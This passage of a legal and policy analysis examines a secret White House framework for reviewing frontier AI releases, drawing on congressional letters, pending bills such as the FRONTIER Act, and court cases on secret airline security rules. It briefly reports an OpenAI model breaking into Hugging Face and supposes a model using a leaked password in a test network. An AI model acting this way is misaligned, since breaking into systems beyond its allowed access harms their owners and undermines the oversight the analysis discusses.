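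The example supports the argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), but only for some companies. Many developers with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios, and they lose little by not reading it. They may even gain, since companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles than the leaders, as Nolan notes. The secrecy mainly harms developers whose next model might be covered for the first time. There are probably few of them, but they are the most likely to challenge the leaders, so the coalition's worry about competition is reasonable even if most small developers are unaffected.

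### Who gets a model early

Until this summer, developers chose their early users themselves. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak, and both often included large customers. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could have the newest models. Constantin (2026) described this as a shift of power from technology companies to the government in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

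A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. But officials can let the developer choose the public release date and still decide who gets the model before then. According to Bot Mutiny, the index of records withheld in the FOIA lawsuit includes 28 messages to laboratories naming the partners the government had cleared, which supports CNBC's report on early access.

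It is less clear which officials choose the partners. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would have authority over which partners get new models. The executive order makes the selection of partners part of the framework, in a separate section, and does not give the clearinghouse that authority. Officials may have combined the two roles, which would be sensible because organisations that repair software need the best tools for finding flaws, but a company that wants to apply cannot tell from the order where to do so.

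De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at about 100 in early August, and noted that officials had published no criteria for joining. She calls this an industrial policy without accountability. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

The case for giving some organisations a model first is strong. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, recommends that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access before everyone else. Early access can also help people outside the chosen organisations. If a company that makes hospital software uses the model to find a flaw, it can send the repair to every hospital that runs the software, whereas a bank that repairs only its own systems protects only its own customers. The benefit to outsiders therefore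 depends on which organisations are chosen, and a list drawn from a developer's biggest customers may contain too many banks and too few software makers. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed criteria, which are based on what an organisation does, would help officials avoid this.

If two companies sell security testing and only one is a partner, that company can offer customers the new model's abilities weeks earlier. The law firm Fenwick warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that if partner status becomes a real commercial advantage, the selection process "may matter as much as the models themselves". It also pointed out that developers gave favoured customers early access before the government was involved. A private company is generally free to favour its best customers, but officials use public power when they choose partners, so a company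 they turn down has a better claim to be told why.

Allied governments also depend on decisions they cannot see. British officials helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5 before its June launch. The Trump administration later asked developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. The administration had dropped that request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

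Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Unless someone has shown British officials the text, they cannot tell whether their access depends on a written term or on the administration's current preference. London hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so the answer affects their safety too.

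The Center for American Progress offers a hypothetical in which the administration decides before an election that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, and nobody outside knows. No one has reported this happening. The order ties partner status to "secure innovation" and the security of critical infrastructure, which a party committee fits poorly. But hackers do attack political parties, so an official could give a respectable reason for including one. If the published criteria covered national party committees, both would qualify, but someone independent would still have to see the list to confirm that officials had followed the criteria.

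### The case for briefing only a few companies

Officials had practical reasons to invite a small group. Very few companies build models of this kind. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the secrecy, counts three American developers with a clear lead and names only a few others developing such models. If officials had invited hundreds of companies, most would have had nothing to submit, and developers would have said less about their own weaknesses.

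Security clearances may have limited the group further. If officials wanted to discuss classified threats, everyone present needed a clearance. Clearances usually take months to obtain, and foreign nationals generally cannot hold them. Large companies with defence contracts already employ cleared staff, but a start-up may have none. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If officials had emailed the framework to every AI company in the country, foreign intelligence services would probably have had it within days.

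These are good reasons for consulting a few companies while drafting the rules, but weaker reasons for keeping the finished rules from a company that may build a covered model next year. The argument about security clearances applies only to classified passages, and officials could have given uncleared companies a version without those passages.

Several of the framework's terms leaked, and Axios published them on the day of the meeting. Foreign governments can read those reports as easily as small American developers can. Secrecy still protects the parts that did not leak, which may include the most sensitive passages, but it also means small developers must plan from news articles.

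Officials could keep most of the benefit of selective briefing by showing the text, in confidence, to any American developer that could plausibly build a covered model. That would largely satisfy the test of equal access among developers, but it would not help customers, the partners' competitors, or allied governments.

### Two laws on working with selected companies

Congress has twice set public conditions for this kind of cooperation. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when officials set up or use a group of outsiders to get its collective advice. Officials must file a charter stating the group's purpose, and its members must represent a fair balance of views. They must normally announce each meeting in the Federal Register 15 days ahead, let the public attend, and keep detailed minutes. They may close a meeting to discuss classified matters, but the head of the agency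 must give the reasons in writing. The public can read the group's papers, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

If officials had convened the developers as an advisory committee, they would have had to announce the August 4 meeting by July 20. They would also have needed members who could speak for smaller and open-model developers, and perhaps for organisations that wait while trusted partners get access first, although courts have been reluctant to enforce the requirement for balanced membership. The public could have asked to read the draft framework because it would have been a committee document, though officials could still have withheld classified passages.

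The Act probably did not apply, however. The three developers apparently sent their edits separately, and on August 4 officials presented a finished text. The Act covers joint advice from an organised group, but not companies that give their opinions separately or only attend a briefing. Officials can therefore avoid the Act fairly easily, even when the same few companies have all the influence.

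Section 708 of the Defense Production Act covers voluntary agreements among competing companies and the government, which are closer to the framework. It lets competitors cooperate for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust lawsuits, which they could otherwise face for coordinating with rivals.

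In return, the government accepts much more scrutiny. To hold a meeting on August 4 to develop an agreement, officials would have had to publish a notice by July 28 and admit interested outsiders unless they had legal grounds to close the meeting. Representatives of the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, would have attended, and the meeting would have been transcribed verbatim. Before the agreement took effect, a senior official would have certified that it was necessary and sent a copy to Congress. The Attorney General would have published a finding that no arrangement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. The public could then have inspected the agreement, except for classified passages and some other protected material. The agreement would have expired after five years unless officials renewed it.

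The government used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies, and it published the agreement that August. That took about three months, somewhat longer than the 60 days President Trump allowed for the AI framework. The Maritime Administration has also published its agreement with shipping companies that promise to carry military cargo in wartime, although the war plans are secret.

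Officials did not have to use section 708 for the framework. If each developer deals with the government separately and makes no agreement with its rivals, it may not need protection from antitrust law, and an ordinary contract can cover the terms of access. But the Attorney General's finding under section 708 would have been a way to address the coalition's complaint about competition. The Attorney General, as the official responsible for competition, would have had to consider whether the framework disadvantaged companies like Birch more than security required, and to publish the conclusion.

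## Congress's attempts to see the framework and to replace it

Congress did not write the framework or vote on it, and there is no public sign that any member or committee has received the text. A committee could have read it as a classified document without announcing it, but some of the members most likely to know about the framework were still asking basic questions in August.

On August 3, 2026, the day the White House disclosed that the framework was finished, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about how the government restricts AI models. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the effort, sits on the Senate Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's vice chair, also signed, and complained of "opaque standards"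 in his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Gillibrand and Warner would probably have known if officials had briefed the Intelligence Committee on a draft. Fortune, citing Politico, reported that three AI companies had already edited a draft and that a White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more" industry partners.

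Two Democratic senators asked officials in October about the industry's influence on the framework, whose text was still unreleased, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

### Nine questions and no public answer

The five senators asked nine questions in their August letter, which the Office of Senator Schiff published. They asked what standards officials use to judge a model too risky to release, which laws allow a restriction, and which officials decide. They also asked whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can see the case against its model, submit technical evidence and appeal.

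In one question, the senators asked for the legal basis on which officials demand, "formally or informally", that a developer change a model or face a possible export penalty. They also asked how officials record such demands. OpenAI's chief executive had said only that the company made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with the government, so an answer might have shown whether officials had required any of them.

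The senators granted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. That rise may have had other causes, but a hospital choosing software for the next five years has good reason to avoid a supplier whose product might suddenly become unavailable.

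They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would have separated the rules from the sensitive details. The deadline passed in early September, and no answer has become public.

A letter from senators has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the backing of its chair or a majority of its members. Republicans chaired the committees, so a bipartisan request was more promising. On October 13 the White House received a joint letter from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted faster work on safety standards at NIST, more money and expertise for its testing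 centre, and independent tests by the national laboratories and qualified outsiders. No reply to this letter has become public either.

### The intelligence director's task force

Cantwell and Rounds addressed their letter to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Clayton chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump announced the task force on October 4.

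A sensible argument for giving Clayton this job is that his office coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director sets the threshold for covered models. Someone in that position can connect an intercepted message about a planned attack with a test result showing that a new model could carry it out.

The appointment may also affect which members of Congress learn about the reviews. The intelligence committees oversee Clayton and do much of their work behind closed doors. Closed sessions suit questions about foreign hackers better than questions about which American companies get a new product first. Nothing public shows whether the task force has taken over the framework. The cyber director's office was still answering the FOIA suit for all the defendants on October 30, but the suit began before the task force existed.

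### What a president may do without a statute

The usual starting point is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Robert Jackson described three situations in a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily.

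A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, because the president then acts with the powers of both branches. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on the office's own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". When a president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action can stand only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

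The government needs very little legal authority to invite a developer to submit a model for testing, so an invitation should be lawful even if Congress has been silent. It needs much more to order a developer to stop a release. Commerce acts with Congress's authority when it uses the export laws within their limits. It lacks that authority, and may be acting against Congress's wishes, if it exceeds those limits or if officials threaten export controls to enforce a waiting period that the export laws do not cover.

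*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system for approving AI releases would require new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The framework avoids this problem only if it is not an approval system in practice.

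Jackson thought that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" could sometimes make room for presidential action. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of private claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. A defender of the framework might use this reasoning to argue that Congress has accepted it by leaving it alone. Congress's silence may well count as acceptance of voluntary AI testing, which has gone on in public since 2023, but it is poor evidence that Congress accepts terms its members have apparently not read.

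### Why a voluntary rule is hard to take to court

A federal court can hear a case only if the defendant has injured the plaintiff in a way the court can remedy. A developer that waited 30 days to release a model could claim lost sales, but the government would reply that the developer chose to wait. A hospital that had to wait for the model would have a weaker case, because the developer's choice would be the immediate cause of its delay.

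The plaintiff also needs a law to sue under. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a court review an agency's final action if it has legal consequences. A framework that imposes no duties appears to have none, and the Act does not apply to the president personally. A plaintiff could argue that officials treat the framework as binding even though it is labeled voluntary. To prove this, the plaintiff would want the framework's text and officials' messages about it, both of which the government is withholding.

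Members of Congress cannot easily sue on their own behalf, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members generally lack standing to challenge a law for reducing Congress's power.

The framework is hardest to challenge when every company complies. If officials punish a company that refuses, it can at least challenge the punishment, although Congress has limited judicial review of export controls.

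### The case for leaving it to the executive

The executive has the intelligence agencies and can act in days. Commerce stopped Anthropic's models three days after their launch, and officials finished the framework within the 60 days the president had allowed. A bill can wait longer than that for a hearing. Even after a bill passes, agencies may need months to write regulations, and Mark and Scher, who favour regulation, worry that the ordinary procedure is too slow for AI. The framework is also voluntary, and Congress can still replace it.

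The framework is a standing procedure, so officials could have sent its seven pages to the relevant committees in August without delaying any review. Speed is a strong reason to let officials halt a dangerous model before Congress can debate it, but not a reason to withhold the procedure itself. The need to protect intelligence does not explain their failure to share it either, because committees routinely read classified documents. Whether officials are only asking for cooperation depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and the head of BIS has told Congress that his bureau has tools for dealing with such companies.

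Relying on the executive alone has other drawbacks. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the government scrambled in June to use powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. Even assuming the decision was justified, LawAI wanted legislation as soon as possible. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, points out that Trump's supporters may like the executive having this much discretion now but would not under a Democratic president.

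### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposed replacement is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold President Biden's 2023 order used. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations after inviting public comment.

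Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Each year they would also have to hire an independent auditor to check that they had followed those plans, and publish the audit with sensitive passages removed. Any developer of a covered model would have to publish a report on the model, including its risk assessments, by the day of release. A developer could black out trade secrets or anything that endangered national security, but would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, and send Commerce the full version.

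The largest developers would also have to pay for ongoing assessments by independent organisations that Commerce licenses. The reports that Commerce received would be exempt from FOIA, so no one could obtain them through a lawsuit like Protect Democracy's.

The bill would let Commerce halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The halt could also cover the developer's own use of the model.

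| Stage | Longest duration | Must Commerce publish the order? | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | 45 days | No | A hearing officer whom the commerce secretary may appoint |
| Final order | 90 days | Yes, with redactions | Federal court in Washington |
| Renewal | 90 days each time, with no limit on renewals | Yes, with redactions | Federal court in Washington |

Every order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A developer that asked for a hearing within ten days would get a decision within 30 more days, and Commerce would have to justify the order and show the developer the information behind it. Congress would receive each order within three days, unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary.

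Under these rules, Anthropic would have received written reasons on the first evening in June. The rules might also have prevented the order, because Commerce would have had to connect the flaws Amazon's researchers found to a catastrophe of the required size.

The bill is weakest in its rules for the first 45 days. Courts could not normally intervene until Commerce had issued a final order, and the commerce secretary could choose the hearing officer. Commerce would have to publish a decision to lift a provisional order, but it would not have to publish anything if it let the order expire. The developer could presumably announce the halt itself, unless classified information prevented it.

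The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used another law for the same purpose would then be acting against a decision of Congress, which is Jackson's weakest position. Officials could probably still ask developers to delay a release, because a request is not a restriction. The summary contains no provision that would repeal the executive order or make the White House publish the framework, so the framework could stay secret alongside the new public law.

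### The competing proposals

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders, in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Their September 2025 bill, S. 2938, would put the programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. This resembles the framework, except that participation would be mandatory. A public law would give the programme clear legal authority, but outsiders would still have trouble checking the tests because they would be classified.

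The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require AI companies to build in a switch that lets a person shut a system down. The bill appeared in July, days after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, according to Settra (2026), in *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026*. A switch could stop a model that was already causing harm, but it does not replace a procedure for reviewing releases, because someone would still have to decide when to use it, whether to tell the public, how long the system should stay off, and who should hear the company's objections.

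Warner's bill would set up an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board a new model at least 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 days under the framework. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

Cantwell published an outline of principles on October 7. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write transparent, measurable standards, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. This would be a real licensing system with public criteria. A model that failed would have to wait until it passed, however long that took. A law based on the outline would therefore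 need a fast appeals process, or one mistaken auditor could keep a safe model off the market for months.

Senate negotiators have also discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they had done so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A "reasonable steps" standard can adapt as the technology changes, but developers could not know in advance what it required unless officials published guidance.

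### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and there was no public report of either chamber passing one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on July 23 and had not advanced by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other or related AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

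The Senate came closest to a decision on September 29, when Warner asked it to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he wanted a role for "independent judges". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Cruz had been working on another bill with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that their talks had stalled.

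House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch at the White House with technology executives that day and did not commit to any legislation. The public agreement that Trump and the executives signed left open the possibility that its promises would become law "over time". Some companies want legislation sooner. OpenAI, which had accepted the delay of GPT-5.6, was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in September, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

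This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the committees will have to start over.

### What a classified briefing would fix

Officials could give the framework to the intelligence committees without a new law. The National Security Act already requires the executive to keep those committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The NSA's secret benchmark probably counts as such an activity. The framework, an agreement about when a company may sell its software, less clearly does, so officials could brief the committees on the benchmark and still withhold the framework.

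A full briefing would show the rules to people who do not work for the president. The committees have members from both parties, so they would probably notice if officials had made one party's organisation a trusted partner and refused the other's. They could compare the threshold with the models officials had chosen to review. They also help set the NSA's budget, which gives them a way to insist on changes. This would partly meet the test of outside review, with little risk to the benchmark.

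But the intelligence committee members could not tell a small developer what the framework requires, or a hospital why it has to wait. They would also have trouble acting on what they had learned, because they could not explain a flaw in the framework in an open hearing to the Commerce committees, which write most AI legislation. If the secret text let officials extend a review indefinitely, for example, a member could vote for a bill with a time limit but could not reveal why it was needed. Similarly, members of the intelligence committees knew about the bulk collection of telephone records but could not warn the public. The Senate has a procedure for publishing classified information over a president's objection, but it is slow and senators very rarely try it.

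A briefing could even strengthen the president's legal position. If the committees read the framework and did nothing, the government could cite their inaction as a sign that Congress had accepted it. Members who objected would find it hard to show otherwise, because their objections would be classified too.

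## Secret rules for air travellers

American airline passengers have long been subject to security rules that officials and airlines can read but passengers cannot. A man who refused to show identification sued over these rules and lost, although nobody ever let him see the rule. A group of people barred from flying also sued and won, at least at first, because nobody would tell them whether they were on a list or why.

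### The identification rule

On July 4, 2002, John Gilmore went to Oakland airport with a ticket to Baltimore and refused to show identification. When he asked whose rule it was, a Southwest clerk guessed the Federal Aviation Administration's, another employee called it a government law, and a supervisor said it was the airline's own policy. He tried United in San Francisco the same day. An agent told him there was no way around the requirement, but the airline's ground security chief said he could fly without identification if he accepted a closer search. Gilmore refused to let anyone search his bag by hand and went home.

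A member of United's security staff told Gilmore that the rule was in government "security directives", which the staff could not show him. Officials revised the directives as often as weekly, passed them on orally and varied them by airport, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (Paez, 2006).

The directives were "sensitive security information", which is unclassified. Congress had told the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, to forbid disclosures of security information that would harm transportation security. The agency's published regulations put every security directive in this category, whatever it contains. The agency gives such information to transport companies that need it for their security work, according to TSA's *Security Regulations*. An airline clerk can therefore apply a directive without a security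 clearance but may not show it to a passenger. The passenger can at least look up the law that keeps the directive secret, whereas Congress has passed no comparable law for AI release rules.

The government at first refused to confirm that the identification rule existed. Shortly after hearing argument, the appeals court ordered the government to hand over the directive under seal. The judges read it without showing it to Gilmore or his lawyers, and in January 2006 they ruled against him.

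Judge Richard Paez wrote that Gilmore had "actual notice" of the policy, because airline staff had told him to show identification or accept the search. This resembles FOIA's rule that an agency may apply an unpublished policy to someone who knows its terms. The policy did not threaten Gilmore with prosecution, and he could leave the airport. The Constitution does not give anyone a right to a particular form of transport. Gilmore had argued that a secret rule let airline staff do as they pleased. The judges replied that the directive gave staff clear standards and detailed instructions and applied to every passenger.

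The private reading was a real check because three judges who did not work for the TSA confirmed that the right official had issued the directive under proper authority, which no passenger could have established. But they heard no argument from Gilmore's side about the text. He also received rather poor notice, since the sign at United's counter listed identification as mandatory and omitted the search option. He learned the actual terms only because he kept asking.

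The TSA had meanwhile decided that publishing part of the rule would improve security more than hiding it. In 2004 it announced that it required airlines to ask passengers for identification at check-in, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2006). The TSA kept the directive itself secret. The Supreme Court declined to hear Gilmore's appeal.

### The no-fly list

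The government also keeps a list of people it suspects of being terrorist threats, whom airlines may not carry to, from, within or over the United States. Thirteen American citizens who believed they were on it challenged the procedure for getting off. *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, describes what happened to them, and the government did not contest their accounts for the purposes of the ruling. Ayman Latif, a Marine veteran, could not fly home from Egypt for medical evaluations and lost disability benefits of $899 a month. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran, took 12 days to get home from Colombia by way of Panama and Mexico.

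An FBI agent told another plaintiff, Stephen Persaud, that the only way off the list was to "talk to us". Agents offered to help Amir Meshal get off it if he became an informant. The criteria were secret, so neither man could tell whether he was listed because he seemed dangerous or because the FBI wanted his help.

A traveller could complain to the Department of Homeland Security. The FBI's Terrorist Screening Center, which compiled the list, then reviewed the case, and the department sent a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the person was on it. The traveller could go to court, but the government showed its evidence only to the judges, who decided whether officials had reasonably applied the secret criteria. Those criteria required only "reasonable suspicion", the same low level of evidence police need to stop someone briefly on the street.

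Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Judge Anna Brown weighed how much the travellers had lost, how likely the procedure was to produce mistakes that better safeguards would prevent, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. The travellers had lost a great deal, and the government had a very strong interest in stopping terrorism and protecting its sources. The risk of mistakes therefore mattered most. In an earlier case, an official had mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim on the list in 2004, and the government did not discover the error until 2013.

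Brown thought that a judge's review could do little to correct such mistakes, because the judge saw the same one-sided file as the officials. Suppose officials suspect a man because of a trip abroad. He may have a wedding invitation that explains the trip, but he won't think to send it unless he knows that the trip made them suspicious.

In June 2014 Brown ruled that the procedure violated both the Constitution and an instruction from Congress to let travellers correct errors. The government had to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and give them enough of the reasons to respond to them. It could do this by providing an unclassified summary or by showing the classified reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance. It could withhold the reasons altogether only after considering the individual case, and a court had to be able to review that decision.

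### What the government changed

In April 2015 the government announced a new procedure in the Department of Justice's *Notice Regarding Revisions to DHS TRIP Procedures* (2015). Americans whom an airline has turned away can now find out whether they are on the list. If they ask for more, officials send a second letter giving the criterion they applied and, where they think it feasible, a summary of the supporting information. Travellers can reply in writing, and the head of the TSA, rather than the centre that compiled the list, makes the final decision. Several of the plaintiffs learned through this procedure that they were not on the list.

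The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the plaintiffs, called the changes "grossly inadequate" and said that one client had received a single cryptic sentence, according to The Intercept (2015).

The criteria are now public too. In 2014 Brown, who had read them privately, would not describe them because they were sensitive security information. *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher 2019), the appeals court's later opinion in the same case, lists all four. They cover threats of terrorism against aircraft, the American homeland and US government facilities abroad, and threats of violent terrorism anywhere by someone able to carry it out. A terrorist would learn almost nothing from this list, which makes the years of secrecy hard to justify.

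### How the later rulings came out

Four men remained in the case by 2019, when the appeals court upheld Brown's ruling against them. In 2016, she had approved the new procedure as applied to them after the government privately explained to her what it had withheld.

Judge Raymond Fisher wrote that people on the list are presumptively entitled to a full statement of reasons. Officials may withhold a reason only if it is classified, truly affects national security, and cannot safely be summarized or shown to a lawyer with a security clearance. They must also explain to a judge what they withheld and why no less drastic measure would work.

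The court applied this demanding test leniently. Officials told one man only that they had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen in 2010. The judges read the classified file and concluded that officials could not safely tell him anything more. The others had received fuller summaries, and the judges thought further disclosure would not have helped them get off the list. The ACLU (2019) objected that the four had never faced criminal charges and had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

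The men also argued that nobody could have known the criteria when they did the things that put them on the list. Fisher, citing Gilmore's case, replied that the men needed fair notice of the policy but not of its written criteria. Papers, Please! (2019), a website that campaigns for the freedom to travel, asked whether the government may ban people from flying for past conduct that it had never disclosed as a ground for a ban.

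The objection is fair, because airline staff had told Gilmore what to do before he chose, whereas nobody had told these men which trips or associations would count against them. Fisher granted that the criteria's failure to name specific conduct was "a valid concern". He thought it did not help these plaintiffs, since anyone would expect the conduct the government alleged, such as weapons training with militants, to raise suspicion. The men disputed the allegations, and the court did not decide whether they were true. Someone on the list for a less obvious reason might have a better case.

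### A demand and a finding

The two disputes suggest a distinction between a secret text whose requirements officials communicate and secret criteria that officials use to decide a person's case. Gilmore knew what he had to do to board. Reading the rest of the directive might have shown him that the rule was foolish, but he did not need to read it to comply. The people on the no-fly list had no instructions they could follow in order to board. To get off the list, they had to show that officials were wrong about them, so they needed to know what officials believed.

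This distinction is an inference from the results, and Brown gave other grounds for treating Gilmore's case differently. An identification check is a much lighter burden than an indefinite ban, and a traveller can cross the United States by train but has no practical substitute for flying overseas. A court might therefore uphold secret criteria if their consequences were mild.

Birch, the invented developer that has not read the AI framework, could be in either position. If officials ask it to provide its model on March 1, for 30 days, in a secure environment with detailed logs, Birch knows what to do, much as Gilmore did, and reading the framework would add little. But the framework would have helped Birch earlier, when it was planning its launch, and Birch might also be able to use it to check whether officials were asking for more than the framework allows.

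Gilmore also knew that he would not be allowed to fly if he refused, whereas Birch does not know what would follow a refusal, because the head of BIS did not say in his warning when his bureau would act. If a refusal could lead to an export order, the court's reasoning in Gilmore's case would be a poor defence of the framework.

The finding that Birch's model is covered is more like a place on the no-fly list, because it depends on a classified threshold. Suppose the government's testers accidentally left a password in a practice network, the model used it to get in, and the testers concluded that the model could break into well-defended systems. Birch's engineers might spot the mistake within minutes if they saw a log of the test, but they couldn't if they received only a letter with the word "covered".

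Under a procedure like the one for travellers, officials would tell Birch which criterion its model met and summarise what the model did, and Birch could reply in writing. Someone other than the director of the NSA would then make the final decision. If a summary revealed too much about the test, officials could show the log to a Birch engineer with a security clearance. The executive order does not guarantee Birch any such explanation.

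In some ways it should be easier to give reasons to a developer than to a suspected terrorist. A suspect's file may include an informant's name, and a warning may help the suspect escape. Test logs contain no informants' names, and Birch has volunteered to cooperate. The main danger is cheating on the tests, so officials would have good reason to describe the result without revealing the tasks.

### How far a company resembles a traveller

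The constitutional guarantee of due process applies when the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Brown found that the travellers had lost liberty, because they could hardly travel abroad, and that their reputations had suffered. A company has no comparable freedom to travel. If Birch joins a truly voluntary review, the government has arguably taken nothing from it, so Birch would have no constitutional right to reasons.

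An order to stop a release would be different, since Birch owns the model and would lose sales. Courts have protected organisations in such cases. In 2001 the appeals court in Washington held that the State Department must normally show groups the unclassified evidence before designating them as terrorist organisations, a step that freezes their money in American banks. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the same court extended similar protection to a company that the president had ordered to sell its wind-farm projects on national security grounds. In a passage Fisher quotes, the court wrote that a security interest justifies "withholding only the classified information".

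The government has won some of these cases. In 2004 the court in Washington let it revoke two foreign pilots' American licences without telling them the facts behind the decision, which were classified. The pilots had not flown commercial aircraft in the United States for years, and the court thought their interest was small compared with the danger of another hijacking. A developer facing a 30-day delay might also lose. Anthropic's position in June was closer to that of an organisation with frozen accounts, because customers were already using its models.

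Courts also tolerate vaguer rules that regulate only business. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that companies can be expected to read the relevant law before they act, and may be able to ask officials what it means. Birch cannot read a classified threshold, but it can ask whether its model is covered. The answer will not help it predict the result for its next model unless officials explain it.

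Even if Birch has no constitutional right to reasons, a mistaken finding may keep a useful model from hospitals and security firms, and Birch is best placed to correct it. But an appeal can correct only findings that are too strict. A traveller wrongly put on the list will complain, and so will a developer if officials wrongly place its model above the threshold. If they wrongly place a dangerous model below it, the developer has no reason to object, and nobody outside the government will know enough to do so.

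## The government's process for disclosing software flaws

American intelligence agencies sometimes find a flaw in software before its maker does. If they tell the maker, it can repair the flaw for everyone. If they stay silent, they can use the flaw to break into a foreign government's computers, but a criminal who finds it too can use it against an American hospital. Engineers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the maker has had no time to fix it. Agencies choose between disclosure and silence through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. ("Equities" is the officials' word for the interests that different agencies have at stake.)

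A software maker can't contest the government's decision to keep a flaw secret, because it doesn't know the flaw exists. For years it couldn't read the procedure for making these decisions either. Most of that procedure is now public, but decisions about particular flaws are still classified.

### From the 2010 policy to the lawsuit

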